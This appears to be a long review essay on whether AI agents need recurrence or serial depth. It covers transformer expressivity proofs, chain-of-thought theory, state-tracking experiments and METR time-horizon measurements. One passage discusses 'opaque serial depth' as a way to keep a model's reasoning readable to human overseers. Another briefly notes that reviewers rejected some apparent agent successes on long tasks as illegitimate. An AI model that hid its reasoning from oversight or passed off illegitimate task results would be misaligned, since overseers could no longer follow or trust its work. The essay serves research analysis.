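The transformer's results are harder to interpret. At depth 4, the versions with one to seven layers got at least 98% of their training programs right, but none got more than 82% of new ones. (The eight-layer version got only 72% of training programs and 68% of new ones, so its training probably went wrong.) A near-perfect training score with a poor score on new programs usually means that a network has memorised its examples. Even a very shallow network can do that, so the training scores don't prove that the transformer had enough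 depth to run the programs properly. But Mamba is subject to the same theoretical limit as the transformer, and at depth 4 it did slightly better than the LSTM. Keiblinger could reply that a Mamba layer can carry out more steps than a transformer layer, but his theory gives no reason to expect that.

A more likely explanation is that transformers are inefficient at learning this kind of task. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples different networks need. In one task, the networks had to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and they were trained only on the final answer. For strings of up to 10 bits, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples and an LSTM needed 21. For strings of up to 20 bits, the LSTM needed 64 and the transformer never learned the task. Six layers were enough, since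 combining 20 bits in pairs takes only five rounds.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that transformers learned each length more or less separately, so practice on short sequences hardly helped with long ones. Keiblinger was counting on this kind of transfer when he mixed short and long programs. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar failure in a transformer trained to track rearrangements of three objects, which fitted its training sequences but failed on new ones. Two recurrent models stayed accurate for 1,000 steps.

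*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for recurrence, because its experiment changed little else. In an eight-layer transformer, the final output at each token was fed into the upper layers at the next token. The model was trained on series of 32 swaps among five objects and tested on series of 256. The best recurrent version gave the correct final arrangement 97% of the time, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer scored under 1%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. Without the feedback, the recurrent version also fell to chance. When the state was updated only once every four tokens, accuracy on 64 swaps dropped from 100% to 20%.

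These experiments support a more modest claim than Keiblinger's, namely that recurrence over time helps a network learn an update rule that still works on longer inputs. For training an agent on limited data, that may matter as much as what an architecture can represent in principle.

But recurrence doesn't guarantee success. The LSTM's accuracy also declines, to 86% at a maximum depth of 32. Its accuracy on training programs at that depth was no higher than 87%, so memorisation doesn't explain the decline. The LSTM had enough sequential updates available but didn't learn to use them fully. Similarly, in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), repeated computation extended the lengths that looped models could handle, but only with suitable input representations, and accuracy was still close to chance on much longer sequences.

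The experiment itself also has some problems. The number of training programs rises with maximum depth, from 32,000 at depth 4 to 256,000 at depth 32, so the columns of the table differ in more than depth. Keiblinger gives one figure for each configuration, with no spread across repeated runs. Mamba's accuracy at depth 4 rises and falls between 87% and 98% as the number of layers goes from two to eight, so differences of a few points mean little.

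It is also unclear whether these programs require a chain of steps as long as the program. He compares them to pointer chasing, in which each entry in a list gives the location of the next. The lower bounds he has in mind apply to parallel machines with limited access to the input, whereas attention can reach any position. If the jumps did not depend on the registers, the task would be much like the path-following problem of Merrill and colleagues, which a parallel method can solve by merging jumps in pairs. The registers make this harder, but he doesn't prove by how much.

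### A maze with missing feedback

Keiblinger's other synthetic test uses a maze on a 32-by-32 grid, and the maze is the same in every example. The model reads a list of attempted moves, each followed by its outcome, which is either the direction the agent moved or "unchanged" if a wall was in the way. It then predicts the agent's position. With complete feedback, this only requires counting, so even a model that just adds up its inputs gets everything right.

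He then hid about one in five outcomes. To infer whether a wall blocked a hidden move, the model needs the agent's position at the time of that move.

| Model | 32 hidden outcomes | 64 hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 38% | 27% |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 61% | 46% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 64% | 65% |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 90% | 75% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 93% | 83% |
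| LSTM, 1 layer | 99% | 94% |

With much longer training, the LSTM reached 99% on the harder version too.

This fits the prediction better than the transformer's results on programs do. Accuracy rises with every added layer, and for three of the four transformers it falls when the sequence gets longer. But four layers were enough for 93% accuracy with 32 hidden outcomes spread over about 160 moves, so each layer must have been doing the work of many dependent steps.

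The agent can be in at most 1,024 places, so merging tables in pairs also works for the maze, and it covers 320 moves in nine rounds. This makes the maze a parallel problem in the theorists' sense. It counts as input-length proportional only because the parallel solution may be hard for networks to learn. Accuracy was still rising at four layers, where the tests stopped, so they don't show how many layers a transformer would need to match the LSTM.

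### Applying successive diffs

Keiblinger also tested language models on real code. He gave them a series of diffs, records of the lines each edit added and removed, and asked them to write out the resulting file. The diffs came from tinygrad, a machine-learning library with dense and unusual code. The models were gpt-5-codex and gpt-5-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. He set their written reasoning to the minimum each allowed, to measure what they could take in directly. He estimated from 48 samples how often the file would behave like the true one, using gpt-5-codex as the judge.

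All four models did worse as the number of diffs increased, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 held up better than the others. An ordinary diff includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, and he suspected that Claude was piecing the file together from these lines. When he removed them, every model's accuracy collapsed.

This is weak evidence about serial depth. Without the surrounding lines, a model has to place each edit by line number, while earlier edits keep shifting the numbers. He concedes that this setup may be too harsh, and adding up the shifts can be done in parallel anyway. He also acknowledges that the test includes no hidden side effects and that a model gets a good deal of serial computation from writing out the file token by token. He calls the benchmark an insufficient measure of how well a model understands a codebase.

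On other repositories, accuracy fell more slowly. He thinks the models were guessing plausible code there instead of tracking the edits. All four models date from 2025. None was recurrent, so the results don't show that recurrence would have helped.

### A model that reads the screen

Keiblinger's own design uses a transformer within each moment and an LSTM across time. The input is a series of frames, each showing the full contents of a text terminal with 48 rows and 160 columns, or 7,680 characters. A transformer reads all the characters of a frame in parallel, and a small LSTM condenses the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the frame. Further LSTM layers carry a state from frame to frame and predict the next action, such as typing a piece of a word or moving the cursor. The part that runs across frames accounts for only about 7% of the computation.

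He also has a practical reason for this design. One second of uncompressed high-definition video at 60 frames per second takes up 373 megabytes, and an hour takes up about 1.3 terabytes. A recurrent model can process the video one frame at a time and keep only its state, whereas training in parallel over time usually means holding the whole sequence in memory.

Recordings of people programming are scarce, so he reconstructed them from Git, the system most programmers use to store successive versions of their code. His software compares each version with the next, works out keystrokes that would turn one into the other, and replays them in a small text editor while recording the screen. Before each change, it enters the programmer's own description of it, so the model has some idea of what is coming. The main dataset, from repositories he selected for technical quality, takes up 1.6 terabytes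 after heavy compression.

### Loss and sequence length

The main result concerns the number of frames in each training sequence, L. After s training steps, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next action, is approximately

loss ≈ A(s) × L^(−α(s)).

The exponent α rises from 0.13 after 400 steps to 0.32 after 4,000. After 4,000 steps, each doubling of L reduces the loss by about 20%, according to the fitted curve. The table gives the results after 4,000 steps for a model with 82 million parameters.

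| Frames per sequence | Training loss | Correct actions in a row, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.69 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 3.71 |
| 512 | 0.71 | 5.24 |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 6.20 |

Longer sequences lowered the model's loss more than extra parameters did. A version with 737 million parameters had a loss of 0.73 at 128 frames, while the small model reached 0.71 with 512 frames. Each training step takes longer with longer sequences, but Keiblinger found that the runs with longer sequences eventually overtook the others even at equal training time. He also offers a proof that they always will, assuming the power law holds at every length.

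The table gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The loss falls by about 23% per doubling between 2 and 128 frames, but by only about 15% between 128 and 1,024 frames. If this slowdown continues, the fitted curve predicts too low a loss for very long sequences.

Longer sequences also contain more actions, so the model learns from more data at each training step. At 128 frames, doubling the number of sequences per step lowered the loss from 1.01 to 0.82, almost exactly what the power law predicts for doubling their length. But the extra data can't be the whole explanation, because Keiblinger found that longer sequences still did better in a separate comparison that kept the number of actions per step constant.

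The bigger difficulty is that the power law isn't specific to recurrence. When he replaced the LSTM across frames with attention, the loss also fell as sequences got longer, though it levelled off earlier in training. Only this comparison isolates the benefit of recurrence in the new model, and he ran it on a smaller dataset of toy compilers and interpreters.

Another of his experiments suggests that the improvement doesn't come from tracking hidden state. The model's input was video of Latin paragraphs appearing in an editor. Nothing was deleted or scrolled out of view, so the newest frame always contained the whole text so far. There was no hidden state to track, yet the loss fell with sequence length in the same way.

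Keiblinger suspects that training over long sequences teaches the transformer to build better embeddings, which already contain information relevant to later actions. If he is right, long sequences are useful for training, but the finished agent may not need a long chain of updates when it acts. The experiment tested only how well the models memorised the paragraphs, so its results may not carry over to new text.

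### From keystrokes to planning

The frame-based model involves no reinforcement learning. It imitates keystrokes that a program inferred from finished work, and it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Git stores only the versions that programmers chose to save, so the reconstructed sessions leave out the tests they ran, the files they read and most of their abandoned attempts. The sessions also seem to contain few commands with hidden side effects, although the argument that coding agents need recurrence is based on such commands.

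The best run on the main dataset predicted about six actions in a row before its first error. On the toy compilers and interpreters, a model trained with 256 frames predicted 212. Keiblinger says nothing in the models' output yet sets them apart from ordinary language models, and he reports no signs of planning.

He expects planning to require training sequences of at least 100,000 frames, about 100 times as long as his longest, along with a larger state and more layers. Training time grows in proportion to sequence length, so such a run isn't feasible for now. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the 100,000 figure. It doesn't follow from the power law, which relates sequence length to the loss on predicting keystrokes, because nobody knows how low that loss would have to be before a model began to plan.

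## The argument that models can write their intermediate steps down

Keiblinger expects planning to require a recurrent training run, which is not feasible for now. Supporters of written reasoning think such a run is unnecessary, because an ordinary transformer can already carry out a long serial computation in its chain of thought. When a model learns from finished text, every token is available in advance, so training stays parallel and only generating text is serial. Reinforcement learning keeps only part of this advantage, since the model has to write its chain of thought before anyone can score it.

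### How a written token restarts the layers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a small, fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates if it may write about T tokens. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. For the five-gate circuit in the forced-choice example above, the chain is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The model produces the fourth token like this:

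1. The position encoding, a list of numbers that marks a token's place in the sequence, supplies the type of the next gate (OR) and the locations of its inputs (gate 3 and d).
2. Attention fetches the two values, 1 and 0, from the text.
3. The rest of the network computes 1 OR 0, and the model writes 1.

Gate 4 is three levels up in the circuit, but the model doesn't have to compute all three levels at once, because the output of gate 3 is already in the text. In Li and colleagues' terms, writing a result down resets its depth to zero, so the same few layers are enough for a circuit of any depth.

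The written tokens have to carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues use their proof to explain an earlier experiment, in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots add forward passes, but they don't carry results from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

This construction uses one token per gate, not one per level. A parallel machine can evaluate a circuit with 1,000 gates on each of 20 levels in 20 rounds, but this transformer needs 20,000 tokens. Wider networks can use fewer tokens. If the width can grow as a power of the input length, each token can be the result of any TC0 computation, and a chain of T tokens is exactly as powerful as a circuit made of T + 1 such computations.

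### What longer chains add

Li and colleagues store the circuit in the position encodings, so they need a different transformer for each input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) had already shown how a single transformer can handle every length. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. For each step of the machine, one token records the symbol it wrote, its new internal state and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current place on the tape, then looks for the last symbol written there.

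The lookup is the difficult part, because attention computes averages. A count of 6 appears as 6/30 at position 30 and as 6/50 at position 50, so the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a formula they call the layer-norm hash:

φ(x, y) = layernorm(x, y, −x, −y).

Layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, here rescales a vector to length 1, so the pairs (6/30, 1/30) and (6/50, 1/50) give the same result. Two such results have an inner product of 1 only if the counts are equal, and attention can use this to find the right token.

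The power of the model depends on how fast the chain may grow with the input:

| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
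| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps, and Li and colleagues give a reason. Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten more, each a 0 or a 1. Only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, reject any chain with a token that the model would not have written, and take the answer from the one that is left. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still a fixed power of the input length. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions about rounding, a transformer that writes such short chains can still solve only problems in TC0.

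*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of these results, adds that a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that running a large model a polynomial number of times probably takes too much computation to be practical. Their construction also assumes an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives no weight to anything else.

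The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks. Theorists believe that a shallow transformer can't do three of them in one pass: combining rearrangements of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime, and evaluating circuits. Some models wrote intermediate results and read them back. Others had to predict the same results during training but couldn't read them back, so they received the same information without the extra depth. The models that could read their results back solved the rearrangement task, while those that couldn't mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

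This comparison is good evidence that the added depth matters, but Li and colleagues supplied a correct chain for every training example. For most real tasks nobody has one, so the model must discover useful steps through reinforcement learning.

### One long chain or many short ones

If written tokens help because they add serial depth, one long chain should beat several short ones of the same total length. Suppose a model has to follow a path through 1,000 nodes and covers one node per token. A chain of 1,000 tokens reaches the end. Ten chains of 100 tokens all stop a tenth of the way along, so voting among them only combines guesses. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proved that on certain graph problems one long chain can do as well as exponentially many short ones.

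Liu and colleagues support serial scaling by citing a comparison on mathematics problems from *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025). *L1* used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. The reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.3 points for every 1,000 tokens above or below the requested length. On four sets of problems, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reasoning chain's length. With the same total number of tokens, a majority vote among several chains was almost always less accurate than one longer chain, although voting improved accuracy by more than 10% in some cases.

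Two answers that Aggarwal and Welleck print suggest that depth isn't the only reason extra length helps. The problem is to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens, the model chooses a sound method but adds 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and answers about 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it gets the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer, 540. The short attempt included every necessary step but failed because of an arithmetic error. Extra length gives a model room to check its work, which is useful even on problems that need few dependent steps.

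Equal token budgets also favour the long chain slightly, because each new token attends to more text and so uses more compute. A long chain takes more time than short ones written in parallel.

Other comparisons have found that sequential reasoning works better. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three benchmarks and found that chains building on earlier attempts beat independent chains in 95.6% of configurations. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model checked and revised its solutions to competitive programming problems for up to 16 rounds. Revision beat independent attempts at every token budget, but its gains levelled off. Running 16 of these revision threads in parallel raised the score further.

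By contrast, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting beat repeated revision on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science problems, although it sampled the compute-heavy revision methods only once. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models skipped their thinking phase and wrote a solution directly. Several of these attempts run in parallel gave better results than one full session of thinking, and took much less time.

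A long chain can be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) improved on majority voting by favouring short solutions. An answer with c votes and solutions of length l gets the score c / log l, so four votes for 1,000-token solutions beat five votes for 10,000-token ones. One likely reason long solutions do worse is that a model with a single chain tends to persist with an approach that isn't working. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this tendency to the lack of branching.

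These results are compatible if serial steps help until the chain is long enough for the problem, after which new attempts are a better use of tokens. This explanation is hard to test on ordinary benchmarks because nobody knows how long a chain each problem needs.

### Agents that keep their state outside the model

Besides writing a chain of thought, an agent can keep a file of notes, list the contents of a directory, or run a test and read the output. It can also write a short program that an ordinary processor runs for a million dependent steps, so neither the network nor its text has to supply that serial depth.

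METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length. The agent's time horizon is usually the length at which that chance is 50%. According to the blog emptysqua.re, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

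Newer models are harder to place on this scale. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

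The figures for long tasks are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

Agents that rely on text and tools now complete tasks that take a person many hours. If the models inside them are ordinary transformers, this is strong evidence that such tasks don't require a recurrent state. It is weaker evidence about serial depth, because a 12-hour programming job may consist of 200 small problems, each needing only a short chain of steps.

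Most of the failures below look like poor judgement rather than a model losing track of a long chain of events. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information, although a model that had combined its observations badly might also do the latter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

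### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models can keep track of a state by writing it down. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and wrote the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

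When models had to write the total without any other reasoning, all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in such a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

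H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

In practice, the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier totals with a record containing a chosen share of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but the more mistakes it contained, the more new ones they made. Written state can therefore spread errors as well as preserve results. But Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong.

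Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once, with no limit on written reasoning, and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. All four models date from 2025, so current ones can probably handle longer lists.

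Qwen3-Next, which combines attention with a linear recurrent design related to DeltaNet, did better than larger models that used only attention. This is some evidence that recurrence may help even a model that writes its steps down, though these models also differed in other ways.

### How much depth stays inside

Opaque serial depth is the depth hidden between one readable point and the next. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues follow every path from each readable point to the next one and add up the operations along it, using the same counting rules that gave 9 for the small network with two hidden layers. The total for the longest path is the bound.

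In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens. Between them, information only moves up the layers, so a hidden path passes through each layer at most once, however long the text is. For the Gemma 3 models, this gives the following bounds:

| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
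| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect on depth because only about one layer in six attends to the whole text, and each of those layers adds two steps when the text doubles.

These are upper bounds, measured in elementary operations rather than steps of reasoning. A whole layer of Gemma 3 27B may only fetch one fact from earlier in the text.

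Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that counts opaque depth automatically. Its counts are about 28% higher than those done by hand, because it misses some ways of merging operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, it counted 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less opaque depth. However, their example has only 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48, so the difference per layer is smaller, at about 146 steps against 235.

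Opaque depth grows at very different rates in different designs. In the next table, which omits constant factors, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the list of numbers at each position, and C the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
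| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds the final list of numbers from each pass straight back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token. If Gemma 3 27B did this 1,000 times, its opaque depth could reach about 11.7 million steps. If it wrote 1,000 ordinary tokens, its total serial depth would be about the same, but its opaque depth would stay below 11,700.

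Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems with high serial depth and low opaque depth, so that people can follow the reasoning behind difficult decisions. By their measure, an agent that keeps notes in plain language adds no opaque depth, whereas one that stores lists of activations may add any amount. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as readable takes judgement. Training a model only for correct answers could, for example, gradually make its chain of thought harder to understand.

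### What models can do without writing

Sinha and colleagues repeated their test with long lists of words on models that had to answer immediately. None could add up more than six numbers reliably, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason in writing, managed more than 100. A majority vote among several immediate answers helped only slightly.

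Lack of depth can't explain these failures, because a model can look up the words in parallel, and adding the numbers in pairs takes only a few rounds. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that failed, has more than enough depth for this, but training didn't give it a reliable way to do the whole task in one pass. Sinha and colleagues point out that the task is parallelizable in theory.

Their results support written reasoning as a practical method but cast some doubt on the usual explanation for why it works. Writing raised DeepSeek's limit at least 25-fold on a task that needs hardly any serial depth, so much of the benefit must come from something other than added depth, probably from splitting the task into small steps that the model already performs well. The results of Keiblinger's test with successive diffs, in which he kept written reasoning to a minimum, could have the same explanation.

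### The model still has to read its own text

Keiblinger accepts that a transformer can track a state by writing it down, provided the state is easy to put into words. He objects that the model must still read what it has written. It generates each new token in a single pass of fixed depth over the text so far, so the text, however long, must stay in a form the model can understand in a fixed number of serial steps.

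If the coding agent with the clean-up and build scripts notes down only which commands it ran, it has to work through their effects one after another to know what is on the disk. After 1,000 commands, that means 1,000 effects. If it also writes "the temporary files are gone" as soon as the clean-up script finishes, it can find this later with one lookup.

The proofs about chain of thought depend on notes in which each token records a result, so that attention can find the results it needs at a fixed depth. Keiblinger's objection therefore has little force against a model that writes down the new state after every event, but it does apply to a model that keeps only a log of events and must act on it at once. With more time, a model with only a log can go back through it and write out the state after each event. An LSTM can't do this unless something feeds it the observations again.

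Writing everything down has practical drawbacks, however. At 18 bits per token, copying out an LSTM state of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers would take more than 900 tokens. An agent seldom needs to rewrite its whole state, but some information, such as the exact position of a crumpled cloth, is hard to express in a few words.

Long texts are also hard to use well. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes this problem for models that combine many chains of thought. These models can access the chains only through attention, and models perform worse as their inputs grow longer and contain more distractions. Eventually the text exceeds the available memory and the agent has to shorten it. Keiblinger compares this to the way an LSTM keeps only some information in its fixed-size state. The LSTM can learn what to forget from gradients that pass through the state, but gradients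 can't pass through ordinary written summaries. Reinforcement learning can still reward an agent whose summaries kept the right facts, but a reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which omission caused a failure.

Time is the hardest limit on writing intermediate steps down. At 100 tokens per second, an agent that spends ten seconds on a decision can write 1,000 tokens first, but a robot that must choose a movement 20 times a second can write only five before each choice.

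## The argument that learned shortcuts are enough

The remaining position is that agents seldom need the full chain of dependent steps, so a robot that has no time to write its steps down may not need to take them all. A network can often regroup a long chain into a few parallel rounds. When it can't, a long training run can do the slow computation in advance and produce a policy that chooses each action in one pass. This view doesn't contradict the theorem about the two circuits, which covers only the worst case.

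### Eight moves in three rounds

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the newest input. Take an agent in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. It makes eight moves: right, right, left, right, left, left, right, left.

A recurrent network would update the agent's position eight times. The shortcut works out where each group of moves would take the agent from every possible starting cell, then merges the groups in pairs. Each row below gives the cell where the agent ends up.

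| Round | Moves | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 (right, right) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3–4 (left, right) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5–6 (left, left) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 7–8 (right, left) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Moves 1–4 lead from cell 1 to cell 3, and moves 5–8 lead from cell 3 back to cell 1. Making the moves one at a time gives the same result.

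Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton. Attention fetches the table for a neighbouring group of moves, and the rest of the layer merges the two tables. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the width grows at most with the square of the number of states. That width is small for a corridor but very large for a computer's file system. Twenty on-off settings have about a million combinations, and the network would need a table entry for each unless it could track the settings separately.

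Liu, Ash and colleagues used a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to show that a fixed number of layers, whatever the sequence length, is enough to simulate any automaton that breaks down into resettable memory cells and counters that wrap around. Their general construction can be very wide, but a corridor of any length needs only two layers. The network finds the last time the agent was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. In a transformer they trained on the corridor task, some attention heads did pick out the most recent visit to each wall. The five-cups problem, which is probably outside TC0, doesn't break down in this way.

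### How far a given number of layers reaches

That construction needs different weights for each sequence length, and it leaves out some standard parts of a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both restrictions. They showed that one set of weights works at every length if the model repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times for n inputs. If the layers may all differ, the transformer needs only

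4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 inputs and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. The agent with 10,000 observations would need 61 layers, one more than the transformer in that example has.

They then trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects, using 100 million sequences, and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. The best runs closely followed the line

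layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Doubling the length therefore requires about five more layers, close to the four in the formula. Extra width helped much less. In a six-layer model, each doubling of the width increased the length the model could handle by only about seven inputs.

These results conflict with Keiblinger's prediction that a model loses track once the number of dependent steps exceeds a fixed multiple of its layers. Under that rule, doubling the layers would double the number of steps a model can track, but on the fitted line, going from 12 layers to 24 raises it from about 55 rearrangements to about 310. The rule greatly underestimates how many steps deep transformers can track on automata with few states, though it could still hold for updates that a network can't regroup.

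Transformers handle some long chains better than recurrent networks do. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the model starts from a token, finds the previous occurrence of the same token, moves to the token just after it, and repeats this k times. A transformer can combine two single hops into a double hop, then two double hops into a quadruple hop, so a depth proportional to log k is enough. They proved that this depth is also necessary, and the transformers they trained showed the same threshold. Recurrent networks, including Mamba, can't do the task unless they are very large. The hops lead backwards through the text, but a recurrent network reads forwards, so it has to store information about earlier tokens before later input determines which ones it will need.

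However, solving a problem with few layers can require a lot of parallel work. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, but the input must also include n³ blank tokens as working space. For 128 points, that is 32 layers and about 2.1 million blank tokens. Even with this working space, such a model probably could not solve P-complete problems.

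### Where learned shortcuts break

A shortcut is useful only if training finds it. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Individual runs were unstable, and in some of them accuracy fell as training continued.

These solutions worked less well when the kind of sequence changed. One task was to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. An LSTM can do this by flipping a single bit whenever it reads a one. The transformers seem to have counted the ones and learned separately for each total whether it was odd. A random string of 100 bits almost always has between 35 and 65 ones, so a network trained on such strings has had no chance to learn whether 90 is odd or even. The transformers' accuracy dropped on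 strings with unusual proportions of ones and on strings longer than those in training, while the LSTM remained perfectly accurate.

The transformers also often failed to find a good solution to the rearrangement task when the training data revealed the correct state at only a few positions, but the LSTM still found one. This matters in reinforcement learning because a reward seldom reveals the true state of the environment.

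Liu, Ash and colleagues also had transformers write down each state and attend mostly to recent text. These models learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate on longer strings, but they were slower than the shortcut.

Accuracy of 99% also falls short of exact state tracking. If a coding agent is wrong about whether a file exists, its next ten commands may all fail. Mistakes matter less in board games, where a player can often choose the second-best move and still win. Board games are therefore a good test of approximate shortcuts but not of exact ones.

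### Chess without search

Most strong chess programs search by trying out sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a network could learn to do without. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took about 8,864 days (24 years) of engine time on a single processor.

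They trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It scores every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the highest-scoring one. The scores don't depend on one another, so the program can compute them all at once, and the longest chain of sequential steps is still 16 layers.

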